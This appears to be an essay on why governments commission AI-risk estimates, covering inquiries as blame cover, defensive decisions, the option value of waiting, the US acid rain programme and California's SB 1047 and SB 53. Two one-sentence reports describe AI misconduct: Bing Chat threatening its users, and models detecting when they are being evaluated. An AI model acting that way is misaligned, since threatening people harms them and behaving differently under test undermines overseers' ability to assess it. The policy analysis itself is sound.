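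Ministers may keep appointing inquiries because they wrongly expect the public to blame them less. They may also care more about other audiences, such as colleagues, courts and newspaper editors. Some may hope that an inquiry will make the story fade, although *Scything the grass* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2007) found that media attention to 40 events fell no faster after an inquiry than without one. Hood's method of giving responsibility to an agency looks more promising. Participants in the drug experiments blamed the safety agency most (8.05), then the department (7.11) and the minister least (6.05). But the story they read placed most of the failure in the agency, which may explain these ratings.

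### Defensive decisions

In *C. Y. A.* (office slang for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) describe managers who hire consultants after making up their minds, so that they can blame the consultants if the decision goes badly. This is a defensive decision, in which someone passes over the option they think is best for the organisation and picks one that protects themselves.

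The researchers surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration and asked each how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year "had a defensive component". The average was 2.5. About 80% reported at least one such decision, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

People have little reason to exaggerate how often they make defensive decisions. Artinger and colleagues think the true numbers are higher, partly because managers who feared bad results may not have passed the survey on to their staff. But a decision with "a defensive component" may still have been the best one available. Some of the managers' examples also had little to do with self-protection, such as keeping a poor IT supplier because nobody made the effort to find another.

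The most common examples, at 35%, involved avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates. To avoid a row, one manager kept a senior employee who was damaging the team. Another 19% involved giving in to pressure from superiors. Managers in teams that looked for somebody to blame after a mistake reported more defensive decisions, although a survey can't show that the blame caused them. Managers whose work was directly influenced by elected politicians reported about as many defensive decisions as other managers.

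These results show that officials often protect themselves, but they don't show how often officials commission research to do so. Asked in the survey what would reduce defensive decisions, 49% of the managers who suggested a remedy wanted more information or resources. Yet shortages of either accounted for only about a sixth of the examples of defensive decisions, while conflict and pressure from superiors accounted for more than half. This suggests that some managers ask for information when their real difficulty is a conflict they want to avoid.

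In a later experiment, reported in *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave 315 managers in a large organisation scenarios about imaginary teams. Managers made more defensive decisions when the team was an unsafe place to admit mistakes and its leader also seemed inauthentic. Either a safe team or an authentic leader was enough to offset this effect. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the survey, but it measures what managers say they would do.

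Protecting a reputation can also lead officials to collect less evidence. Dzimwasha, Davison and Hodgkin (2025), in *Rapid policy making*, surveyed 135 British policy officials and interviewed 32 people from the civil service and research institutes about urgent work outside real emergencies. Ministers often wanted an "announceable", something to present to the public quickly, and this weakened the evidence and the comparison of options. One official said that a consultation on compensation for infected blood was "pretty meaningless" because there was too little time to consider the responses. A minister who needs to look decisive within days won't wait for an eighteen-month study of AI risk, though she may well announce one to show that she is acting.

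### The case for public justification

Using an estimate to justify a choice can be honest, and it can supply the public reasons that Narayanan and Kapoor want from governments that restrict people's freedom. If a minister publishes the estimate behind an expensive AI rule, companies and opposition parties can attack its assumptions. Even if she had already made up her mind, the prospect of that attack could have discouraged her from choosing a policy she couldn't defend. Weiss also saw some good in political uses of research, because a study with committed supporters is more likely to affect the outcome. She thought researchers should at least make such work available to every side.

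A shared estimate also helps people coordinate. An electricity regulator, a bank and a hospital will probably prepare better for AI-assisted cyberattacks if they assume roughly the same severity. The shared assumption can be useful without being the best available forecast, but it has to be reasonably good, because if it is badly wrong, all three will be unprepared at the same time.

Central banks openly use forecasts both to make decisions and to explain them. In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting "in support of decision-making and communications". Every quarter, the Bank's staff and the committee that sets interest rates prepare a three-year economic forecast, which the committee uses in its decisions and then publishes. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke,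 2024) explains that policy works better if people understand what the Bank is doing and expect inflation to stay under control, so publishing the forecast to justify a decision also helps the decision succeed.

Bernanke also found that the public forecast could mislead. It normally assumes that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, even when the committee disagrees. The Bank's headline numbers may then differ from what the committee believes, and they don't by themselves explain its decision. He recommended giving the central forecast less emphasis and publishing alternative scenarios beside it, so that outsiders could see which risks had worried the committee and how its plans would work out if its assumptions were wrong.

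An AI ministry could copy this by, for example, showing that the safeguard is worth its cost at a 5% risk but not at 0.5%, and explaining why the minister leans towards the higher figure. Earning the same trust would be harder. Bernanke could compare the Bank's record with those of six other central banks, and he found that its recent forecasts had deteriorated about as much as theirs. Nobody can check estimates of a ten-year catastrophe risk that quickly, so an AI panel's authority would depend much more on its members' reputations.

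### When justification does harm

A minister who needs to win an argument has a reason to publish a more precise figure than the evidence supports. When expert estimates fall on both sides of her 2% threshold, her decision depends on which experts she trusts. Publishing "3%" hides her choice of experts from the people entitled to question it. It also leaves her open to criticism if the next panel estimates 1%.

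Selective publication can mislead people even when every published study is honest. Suppose the risk is either 0.5% or 5%, a member of parliament gives the higher figure a weight of 0.4, and each study has a 75% chance of pointing to the right one. If a ministry commissions one study and publishes it whatever it finds, a result pointing to 5% should raise the member's weight to 0.67. If the ministry secretly commissions three independent studies and publishes only one that points to 5%, it has a 58% chance of finding one even when the risk is 0.5%. The published study should then raise her weight only to 0.53, or to 0.47 if the ministry commissioned five. But she can't adjust for this if she doesn't know how many studies there were. Feldman and March warned officials not to take information at face value when the people supplying it have rival interests.

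The worst outcome is that a report replaces a safeguard. Suppose that in the blame example the minister's blame for needless regulation is only 2, with the other figures unchanged. Without a panel, she adopts the safeguard. But suppose appointing a panel would let her say after a catastrophe that she had taken the danger seriously, which would cut her blame for doing nothing from 60 to 10. She would then appoint the panel and drop the safeguard, at an expected loss to the public of 1.5. This could happen even if the panel made no mistakes and never recommended dropping the safeguard, because the minister could cite its accurate warning about the risk as proof that she was dealing with it.

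## Delay, and when waiting is worth it

A minister can also commission a study so that she doesn't have to decide until it is finished. She may be stalling or sensibly waiting for better information, and she would give parliament the same reason in both cases.

### The option value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow, the former wartime forecaster, later helped to work out when it pays to wait for better information. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied choices that nobody can reverse. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument using a tract of wild land. Its owner can develop it now, or leave it alone and decide again later. Development is permanent. She doesn't yet know what the land will be worth in either state, but she will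 know by the time of the second decision. If she leaves it alone for now, her expected benefit is

B₁(0) + E[ max( B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ) ) ]

Here B₁(0) is the benefit of wild land in the first period, B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) are the later benefits of wild and developed land, and θ is what she has yet to learn. An analyst who forgets that she will learn it calculates

B₁(0) + max( E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)] )

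The first amount is never smaller than the second, by the same logic as Good's theorem about free evidence. The difference is the option value. Analysts who use average future benefits, as Fisher admits he has done, leave it out and so recommend development too readily.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory costs 100 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 10 today, and from next year it will sell for either 15 or 5, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, a factory built now is worth 110 on average, for a profit of 10. If the firm waits a year, it can see the new price and build only if the price has risen. Its profit would then be 65, or about 59 in today's money. Because the chance of that is one half, waiting is worth about 29.5 on average, which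 is 19.5 more than building now.

Fisher proves that the two theories are equivalent. In both, waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and is still free to act on it.

Arrow and Fisher's theory supported caution about developing land, because building on it couldn't be undone. A minister considering a safeguard has a reason to wait, because she can't recover the money spent on it, but she also has a reason to act, because nobody can undo a catastrophe. The OECD likewise notes that the costs of a policy and the benefits it affects can both be irreversible. A company could use the same theory to conclude that it should hold back a powerful model that it couldn't recall once copies had spread.

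### How long the minister can wait

In the earlier example, the minister's expected cost is 21.5 if she adopts the safeguard now. A study that is right 75% of the time would reduce this to 19.625 if the result were available immediately. Suppose instead that the study takes t years, that the catastrophe is equally likely in each of the ten years, and that the safeguard costs a non-refundable 10 whenever she adopts it.

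If the study points to the lower risk, the delay costs her nothing, because she goes without the safeguard anyway. If it points to the higher risk, she adopts the safeguard after running the full risk for t years when she could have halved it. Given that result, her average probability for the decade is 3.5%, so each year of delay costs 1.75. The chance of that result is 0.45, so the average cost of delay is 0.7875 a year.

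expected cost of waiting = 19.625 + 0.7875t

This reaches 21.5 when t is about 2.4. She should wait for the study if it will take less than 2.4 years, and otherwise adopt the safeguard now. Waiting one year for the study saves her about 1.1, while waiting three years costs her about 0.5.

After about 4.3 years, even an alarming result would not persuade her to adopt the safeguard, because too little of the decade would remain for it to repay its cost. A minister in this position who orders a five-year study has in effect rejected the safeguard, even if she describes the decision as a delay. The exact cutoff depends on ignoring any danger after the tenth year, but a long enough study can still amount to a refusal.

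A better study justifies a longer wait. If it were certain to be right, she could wait up to 4.5 years.

The timing of the risk matters as much. Waiting is worth it as long as less than about 24% of the decade's risk comes before the study's results do. If the risk starts near zero and grows steadily as AI improves, the policymaker can wait almost five years for the results. If half of the decade's risk falls in the first two years, she can wait less than one year.

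AI research can also go out of date while she waits. More time usually makes a study more accurate, but one that takes two years may describe models that nobody uses any more. If this study lost five percentage points of accuracy for every year it took, the longest worthwhile wait would fall from 2.4 years to 1.5.

### Measures that can be undone

The minister's calculation changes if she can cancel the safeguard. Suppose it costs 1 a year instead of 10 upfront, and she can stop paying at any time. She can then adopt it now, run the study and drop it if the result points to the lower risk.

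| What the minister does | 1-year study | 2-year study | 3-year study | 4-year study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 10 now | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Waits for the study, then pays 10 if needed | 20.4 | 21.2 | 22.0 | 22.8 |
| Pays 1 a year while studying, then stops if possible | 19.8 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |
| Waits for the study, then pays 1 a year if needed | 20.0 | 20.3 | 20.6 | 21.0 |

If she pays for the safeguard yearly, using it during the study is cheaper than waiting, however long the study takes, because it saves her 1.15 a year on average and costs 1. If she had thought the higher risk less likely, bringing her average estimate below 2%, she would have done better to leave the safeguard off during the study. When changing her mind costs little, she should do whatever looks best on current evidence and keep looking for more.

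Few measures are completely reversible. Companies spend money on staff and product changes to comply with a new rule, and they don't get it back if the rule is repealed. But an official who wants to wait should be able to name the irreversible losses that acting now would cause. If she can't, her uncertainty about the risk is a poor reason to postpone the measure, though it is a good reason to do research.

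### A decade of research on acid rain

In the 1980s, opponents of pollution controls in the United States used research as a reason to postpone them. Sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power stations was making rain acidic, which damaged lakes hundreds of miles away. In 1980 Congress set up the ten-year National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to research the problem. The United States and Canada also agreed that year to negotiate a treaty on cross-border air pollution.

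Courtney Riordan, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, took part in the negotiations and managed some of the research. According to Riordan's account in *Acid Deposition*, scientists from both countries agreed that sulphur had acidified a few hundred American lakes and about 100 Canadian ones. The Canadians wanted to extrapolate to unstudied lakes and endorse a sulphate limit of 20 kilograms per hectare per year. The Americans objected that the studied lakes might not be typical and that some Scandinavian lakes were acidic at only 10 kilograms. They preferred to estimate how many lakes would be acidic at each of several limits. Such estimates would have helped someone choose a limit, but the Americans thought the data were still too poor to produce them. The talks broke down in 1982.

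President Ronald Reagan and members of Congress from coal states opposed new controls, which they said could cost $4 billion a year for up to 20 years. They wanted to see what a 27% fall in emissions in the late 1970s would achieve, and to do more research before deciding. According to Riordan, those who favoured research over controls assumed that the science had important gaps, that the ten-year programme could close many of them, and that widespread damage was unlikely in the next five to ten years.

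Waiting would have had option value under these conditions if some finding would have led the opponents to accept controls, but none would have. Experts had already given them reasons to accept controls. In 1983 a panel chaired by William Nierenberg, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, recommended meaningful cuts in sulphur emissions, starting with the most cost-effective, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *An Acid Reign*.

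Federal agencies had spent about $303 million on acid rain research by 1987, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO) in *Acid Rain* (1987). The programme had still not issued its first assessment, which was due in 1985. Its annual reports came out 6 to 13 months late and made no policy recommendations, because officials thought the science was too uncertain. They had also cut back the research on economic effects that the law required.

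The late reports are weak evidence of strategic delay, since the GAO found ordinary causes such as short staffing and too many rounds of review by different agencies. The cuts to economic research are more suspicious, because nobody can judge whether controls are worth $4 billion a year without some idea of what the damage costs. But officials said the natural science was more urgent, and they may have believed that.

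Orie Loucks of Miami University in Ohio accused the Reagan administration of wanting assessments that would support "a pre-determined decision" to postpone controls on acid rain. He found in *Science or politics NAPAP and Reagan* that the early actions of the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) were consistent with a strategy of validating inaction. Kulp, a former NAPAP research director, wrote in *Acid Rain* that at the levels of the time, acid rain's measured effects would not grow significantly for half a century. If he was right, waiting did little harm, but that doesn't show that the opponents of controls were waiting to learn anything.

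Reagan avoided clean air legislation throughout his presidency, according to *Acid Rain Controls*. His successor, George H. W. Bush, had campaigned as an environmentalist, and a law became more likely soon after his election, before NAPAP had finished its work. In 1990 Congress required electric utilities to cut their emissions. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* nonetheless treats the law as the programme's legacy and the episode as a model of cooperation between science and government. The research probably helped Congress write a better law, but the timing suggests that the change of president did more than any finding to end the delay.

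### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* calls a similar problem the "evidence dilemma", as quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. Governments that wait may even lose the chance to reduce the harm, for instance if AI's abilities improve in sudden leaps. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel similarly warned that clear evidence might come too late to use. UN Secretary-General António Guterres added that "the cost of waiting is rising", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

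The two possible mistakes are rarely equally bad, though calling the choice a dilemma can make them sound that way. In the safeguard example, wrongly going without the safeguard is twice as bad for the minister as needlessly adopting it, so she can make a reasonable choice today even though she might regret it. Sudden leaps matter because, if they happen, much of the danger could come before the study is published. Waiting makes sense for the minister only if less than about a quarter of the danger comes that early.

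Governments can also choose measures that depend less on the missing evidence. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, describe a guide for policymakers produced with support from the Canadian AI institute Mila. The guide recommends making society less vulnerable, limiting how far harm can spread and staying able to adapt, rather than relying only on predictions. A hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack is better off whether or not AI was responsible. But governments that adopt these measures, or the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, still have to decide what to do about expensive rules aimed only at AI.

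### How much evidence should come first?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can make that evidence harder to get. They list tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change as cases in which industries tried to delay regulation by promoting doubt and calling for more research.

Casper and colleagues mainly criticize a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if governments are to adopt "highly committal policy". The article proposed four milestones: a taxonomy of AI risks, research on how much danger AI adds to existing technology, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions. Casper and colleagues call these milestones too vague to act on and argue that existing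 work may already meet some of them. They also complain that the article did not disclose five authors' industry ties.

They argue that the available evidence is a biased sample. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI system that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so outside researchers could not learn from them. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a system can work well until it suddenly fails. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and an official who counted only observed harms would have rated it safer after each one.

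Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems, for example by banning some uses. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to assess and document risks. A lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which produces evidence. They list 15 process measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

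The safeguard example supports this distinction. Suppose a disclosure rule would raise the accuracy of the minister's study from 75% to 90%. The study would then be worth 3.45 instead of 1.875, so the rule would be worth about 1.6 to her even if it prevented no harm directly. She would gain nothing by waiting for the study before adopting the rule, because the rule's purpose is to improve the study.

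Bommasani and colleagues accept much of this in their report for California. They describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies hid what they knew, and they recommend disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They also say that evidence includes modelling, simulation and history as well as observed harm. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage.

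The remaining disagreement is mostly about costly rules. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. This makes sense for deciding what a safeguard is worth, because a rule on AI can't remove risks that would exist without AI. But it leads to delay if officials refuse to act until somebody has measured marginal risk precisely, because Casper and colleagues are right that any forecast of it will be partly speculative.

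They are less convincing when they invite readers to guess whether a quotation came from a tobacco defender, a climate sceptic or a critic of AI regulation, because people ask for more evidence in much the same words whether their reasons for waiting are good or bad. They may also underestimate how useful process rules can be to a minister who wants to delay. She could pass a disclosure law, announce that she had acted on AI risk and never use the disclosures.

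### California's year of study

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a major AI bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, and California passed a different one a year later. SB 1047 would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

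He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that its rules were the same whether or not a system was used in a risky setting. These would have been reasons to rewrite the bill even if everyone had agreed about the risk, so no forecast could have resolved them.

The same day, Newsom asked three experts for the missing analysis: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. He promised to work with the legislature on the subject in its next session, according to the California Governor's Office in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). In December the group promised a draft in early 2025 and a final report by summer, in its *Update from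 the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). It published the draft in March 2025 and the final report in June.

Their report takes no position on any bill. It relies heavily on the *International AI Safety Report* for the state of the science, and notes that some experts expect large-scale harm within months while others think it is decades away. Bommasani and colleagues found that the evidence had become more worrying since the veto. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and models could often detect when they were being evaluated. The researchers also warned that the opportunity to set up effective rules might not last.

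State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced its successor, SB 53, in February 2025, saying he was "closely monitoring" the experts' work (Tech Policy Press, *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. The new law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, creates a way to report serious incidents and allows fines. It also requires state officials to recommend updates every year (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

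Much of this delay looks worthwhile. The experts met their deadline, the law uses several of the tools they recommended, and the whole process took one year. Newsom had also signed 17 other AI bills in the month before the veto, so he was not avoiding AI regulation in general.

Other facts suggest that Newsom wanted delay or political cover. He vetoed SB 1047 amid industry opposition, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini calls SB 53 a "pared-back" successor. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that Li, one of his chosen experts, had criticised the bill. Casper and colleagues had also objected to the industry ties of five researchers, including Li. When the report came out, Newsom's office used it to attack President Trump in a press release headed *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025).

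The legislation became milder even as the evidence became more alarming. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because the risk was unproven, the new evidence should have made him more willing to accept strict rules. He may have concluded that the state needed information from the companies first, or that a lighter law would be better designed and more likely to survive. Or he may have wanted a lighter law from the start.

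SB 53 mostly regulates process, and by Casper and colleagues' argument such a law didn't need to wait for more evidence. Newsom could have asked for a law like it in 2024, although he had to sign or veto the bill in front of him. The year of study probably helped him and Wiener agree on a law. It is harder to tell whether it helped him decide how dangerous AI was, because in his veto message he named no finding that would have persuaded him to sign something stricter.

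## How the motives could be told apart

Newsom could have appointed the same three experts and thanked them in the same words whatever he wanted from his year of study. But officials with different motives want different things from an estimate, so an observer can learn something about an official's motives from the features she insists on and the ones she ignores.

### Rival predictions

The table describes a minister who has only one motive at a time and who understands what each estimate can tell her.

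| What varies | Deciding better | Escaping ambiguity | Legitimacy or cover | Strategic delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a result could cross her action threshold | Wants the estimate only if it could | Wants it either way | Prefers a result that is sure to support her | Wants it either way, but says it could |
| Accuracy | Pays for more if it could change her choice | Needs a figure she can believe | Needs a figure that critics can't easily discredit | Likes it as a reason for a longer study |
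| A single figure or a range | Accepts a range | Strongly prefers a single figure | Prefers whichever is easier to defend | Prefers a wide range, which invites more research |
| The author's prestige | Cares only if it is a sign of accuracy | Cares only if it makes the figure more believable | Cares even when accuracy is the same | Needs enough to make waiting look reasonable |
| Publicity | Can use a confidential estimate | Can use a confidential estimate | Wants to be able to cite it | Wants people to hear about the study, but not necessarily its result |
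| Delivery date | Before the choice | As soon as possible, even with no choice to make | Before she has to defend the choice | After the choice has become less awkward |
| An unwelcome finding | Changes her choice if it crosses the threshold | Accepts it if it is firm | Hides it, disputes it or orders another study | Asks for more research whatever it says |

The threshold and the delivery date are the best signs of whether an official wants help with a choice. An official who wants help has no use for an estimate that can't change her choice or that arrives after she has made it. A minister who dislikes ambiguity might welcome both kinds of estimate. One who has already decided might prefer a study that can only support her decision.

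Publishing an estimate is a less reliable sign of motive, because someone other than the policymaker may be making the decision. A minister who wants parliament to decide well has to publish the estimate, and she needs an author its members trust.

Prestige can also be informative. Vivalt, Coville and Kc found in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* that policymakers would accept a programme with a 5-point smaller estimated effect on enrolment rates if a local expert recommended it. They may have deferred to the expert's status or reasonably believed that a local expert knows what works locally.

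Officials who want to decide well can still fail the accuracy test. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, showed 1,713 American local government employees pairs of imaginary programmes, such as free lawyers for tenants facing eviction. Each programme came with 15 facts, which the researchers varied at random, and the officials said which of the two, if any, they would recommend. They were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. They were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend a programme evaluated by a randomised experiment than one evaluated by a focus group, a difference that could have been chance, and only 3.2 points more likely when the evaluation had 5,000 participants rather than 20.

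These officials evidently wanted programmes that work, so their indifference to the quality of the evidence doesn't look like a search for comfort. Spohn and colleagues suggest a halo effect. Participants rated the evidence for a programme as more trustworthy when its effect was large, even though the size was unrelated to the method in the table.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found that participants responded more to good news than to bad and took little notice of how uncertain a result was. But Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, found that American education officials preferred larger studies, as the Brazilian officials did. Insisting on accuracy is good evidence that an official wants to decide well, but ignoring it is only weak evidence that she doesn't.

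### What the documents can show

Most ministers will never take part in an experiment, but their departments leave records. The most useful records date from before anyone knew a study's findings, when officials couldn't yet change their account of its purpose to fit the results.

A panel's terms of reference, which set out its task, may name a pending choice and its options. Boswell expects organisations to tie research closely to their goals when they use it to improve their work, and more loosely when they use it for legitimacy. The founders of the European Migration Network asked it to cover the legal, demographic, economic, social and political aspects of migration. An official told Boswell that this mandate was deliberately broad, partly because nobody yet knew what the network's members were good at. A vague mandate can therefore reflect inexperience as well as a search for legitimacy.

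A written threshold is better evidence that officials want an estimate for decisions, especially if it is part of a trigger, a rule set in advance that ties a stated finding to a stated action. A minister who has promised to impose a safeguard if a panel puts the risk above 2% will look foolish if the panel says 4% and she does nothing. Officials who mainly want political cover have good reason to avoid such promises. The lack of a threshold is weaker evidence that officials want comfort, since many who want to decide well have probably never worked one out.

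An observer should compare the report's due date with the date of the minister's decision. If she postpones the decision until the report is ready, the observer should ask whether she could have gotten a quicker study, and what she would lose by adopting the measure now and repealing it later.

Publication rules can show whether an official is prepared for bad news. A ministry that promises to publish whatever a panel finds is less likely to be planning to win an argument with selected studies, because it has given up the chance to pick its evidence. It may still want to look competent, and a well-publicised, critical report may even help with that. If an estimate is circulated confidentially to the staff drafting a law, that suggests it is for their use.

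Finally, an observer can check whether ministry staff read the report, whether the policy differs from earlier drafts, and what happened to findings that embarrassed the ministry. An unchanged policy is weak evidence that the ministry wanted comfort, because a useful study will often confirm the original plan.

Researchers can also ask the experts who supplied the advice. *How does the European Commission use scientific expertise?* (2015) reports a survey of more than 100 scientists who had served on the Commission's expert committees about how they thought the Commission had used their knowledge. Experts know what officials asked them and when, but they are rarely present when officials decide, and wanting to believe that officials listened may bias their answers.

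Researchers can also compare many records. *The Politics behind the Consultation of Expert Groups* (Van Ballaert, 2015) examined 260 proposals that four European Commission departments adopted between 2010 and 2013. Advisory groups made up of national officials, interest groups and others had helped prepare about a third of them. Departments were more likely to consult a group when a proposal cut across several policy areas or relied heavily on numerical standards, both of which the paper treats as signs that the department lacked information. A proposal's political sensitivity made no significant difference.

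That pattern fits a search for information better than a search for political support. But Van Ballaert also points out that consulting outsiders lets a department keep rival departments out of a proposal that spans several policy areas, so some of what looks like a need for information could be competition between departments.

### From documents to odds

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, explain how to combine such clues using Bayes' rule. The observer names two rival explanations and decides how likely each is before seeing the record. For each clue, she then asks how probable it would be under either explanation. If D is the decision motive, L is legitimacy and E is the evidence, then

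P(D | E) ÷ P(L | E) = [ P(D) ÷ P(L) ] × [ P(E | D) ÷ P(E | L) ]

Suppose she starts with even odds and finds three markers in a ministry's record. The probabilities here are invented.

The ministry wrote down no threshold. She expects that from 30% of ministries that want help with a decision and 80% of those that want legitimacy, so she multiplies the odds that this ministry wants help with a decision by 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375. The report is due after the decision, which she expects for 10% of the first group and 50% of the second, so she multiplies by 0.2. But the ministry has published unwelcome results, which she expects from 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, so she multiplies by 2.

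0.375 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.15

Odds of 0.15 to 1 give the decision motive a probability of 0.15 ÷ 1.15, or about 13%. The observer should now suspect that the ministry mainly wanted legitimacy, though she has about a one-in-eight chance of being wrong.

Fairfield and Charman recommend thinking about the strength of evidence on a logarithmic scale, as people do about sound. In decibels, the missing threshold counts for about −4, the late report, which is the strongest of the three clues, for −7, and the published results for +3, for a total of −8.

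They also warn that such numbers are partly arbitrary, and see the method as a way to find where people disagree. A defender of the ministry might say that schedules often slip, and that 40% of ministries that want help with a decision would receive the report too late. That change raises the probability from 13% to about 38%. The defender and the critic then know to argue about how government schedules work.

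### How fragile the 13% is

The result also depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

| Changed assumption | Odds | Chance of the decision motive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 13% |
| The observer starts at 3 to 1 for the decision motive | 0.45 | 31% |
| Disorganised ministries tend both to omit thresholds and to get reports late | 0.41 | 29% |
| Ministries that want legitimacy have learned to write thresholds | 0.40 | 29% |
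| Ministries that want help with a decision usually keep thresholds secret | 0.35 | 26% |

Two of these changes together can reverse the conclusion. An observer who started with odds of 3 to 1 and thought that ministries write thresholds for show would end up putting the chance of the decision motive at 55%.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the markers are independent among ministries with the same motive. An understaffed office might both neglect to write a threshold and schedule its report too late, so the two markers would partly be the same evidence. Suppose that among ministries without a threshold, 30% of those that want help with a decision and 55% of those that want legitimacy get their reports late. The late report then multiplies the odds by about 0.55 instead of 0.2. Fairfield and Charman advise judging each clue in light of those already counted.

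Officials can also learn to pass these tests. The staff who ran the little-read European Migration Network already stressed its usefulness to policy. If commentators start to treat written thresholds as a sign of good faith, a ministry that wants legitimacy will write one, perhaps at a level it never expects a panel to reach. In the table, such ministries omit thresholds only 30% of the time, the same rate as other ministries, so a missing threshold no longer helps tell them apart. A binding trigger is harder to fake because it takes effect regardless of the minister's motive for writing it.

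Secrecy hides the most useful evidence. Boswell notes that an organisation that uses research to improve its work has no particular reason to advertise this. A security ministry may have a threshold in a classified paper and act on it without telling anyone. If 70% of ministries that want help with a decision leave no public trace of a threshold, finding no trace multiplies the odds that a ministry wants such help by 0.875, which is almost no evidence against it.

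If motives can be mixed, the observer needs more than two explanations. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating each mixture as a separate rival, such as "mostly legitimacy, with some interest in deciding". Suppose she adds one mixture, under which the three markers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, and considers all three explanations equally likely at the start. She ends with 9% for the pure decision motive, 30% for the mixture and 61% for pure legitimacy. The chance that the ministry had some wish to decide well is then 39%, three times the figure she got by comparing only the two pure motives.

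The ministry's observer can also get a distorted answer by leaving out a motive. In Fairfield and Charman's example, a suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence against him if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. The observer has compared the decision motive only with legitimacy, so she can't tell from her 13% whether the minister wanted to delay. A minister who wanted to delay would normally postpone the decision until the report was ready, so a report due after the decision is evidence against delay as well.

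Policymakers and their motives change over time. The Commission at first wanted reputable independent researchers to run its migration network, but by about 2005 it had given the work mostly to government officials and wanted studies that would inform decisions. Its publications from 2006 would therefore be poor evidence of what it wanted in 2002.

The record is least informative about influence that builds slowly. A minister might commission a panel on AI risk because she wants her department to understand the subject in five years. She has no pending choice, threshold or deadline, so her request looks like a search for comfort or prestige. If the panel's ideas later shape a law, the civil servants who write it may not remember where they got them. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that even their experiments in Brazil missed many such indirect routes.

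### Offering officials a choice of estimates

Researchers could learn more by offering officials estimates with randomly varied features and seeing which ones they pick. Nobody seems to have done this for AI risk, but the method would combine parts of existing studies, including the one in which Brazilian officials bid lottery tickets to get research.

Each official would read about a proposed AI safeguard, say which way she leans and state her action threshold. She would then see two offers of an estimate and choose one or neither. She must be able to choose neither, because an official who only wants help with the decision should turn down an estimate that can't affect it. She would make six such choices, and a computer would set the features of each offer at random.

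| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Possible findings | On both sides of her threshold; all on one side |
| Accuracy on similar questions | Right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time |
| Form | A single figure; the same figure with a range |
| Author | A famous panel; a little-known team |
| Publication | In full, whatever it finds; confidential; as she decides after reading it |
| Delivery | Two months before the decision; two months after it; in eighteen months, with the decision postponed |
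| Cost | A small or large share of her research budget |

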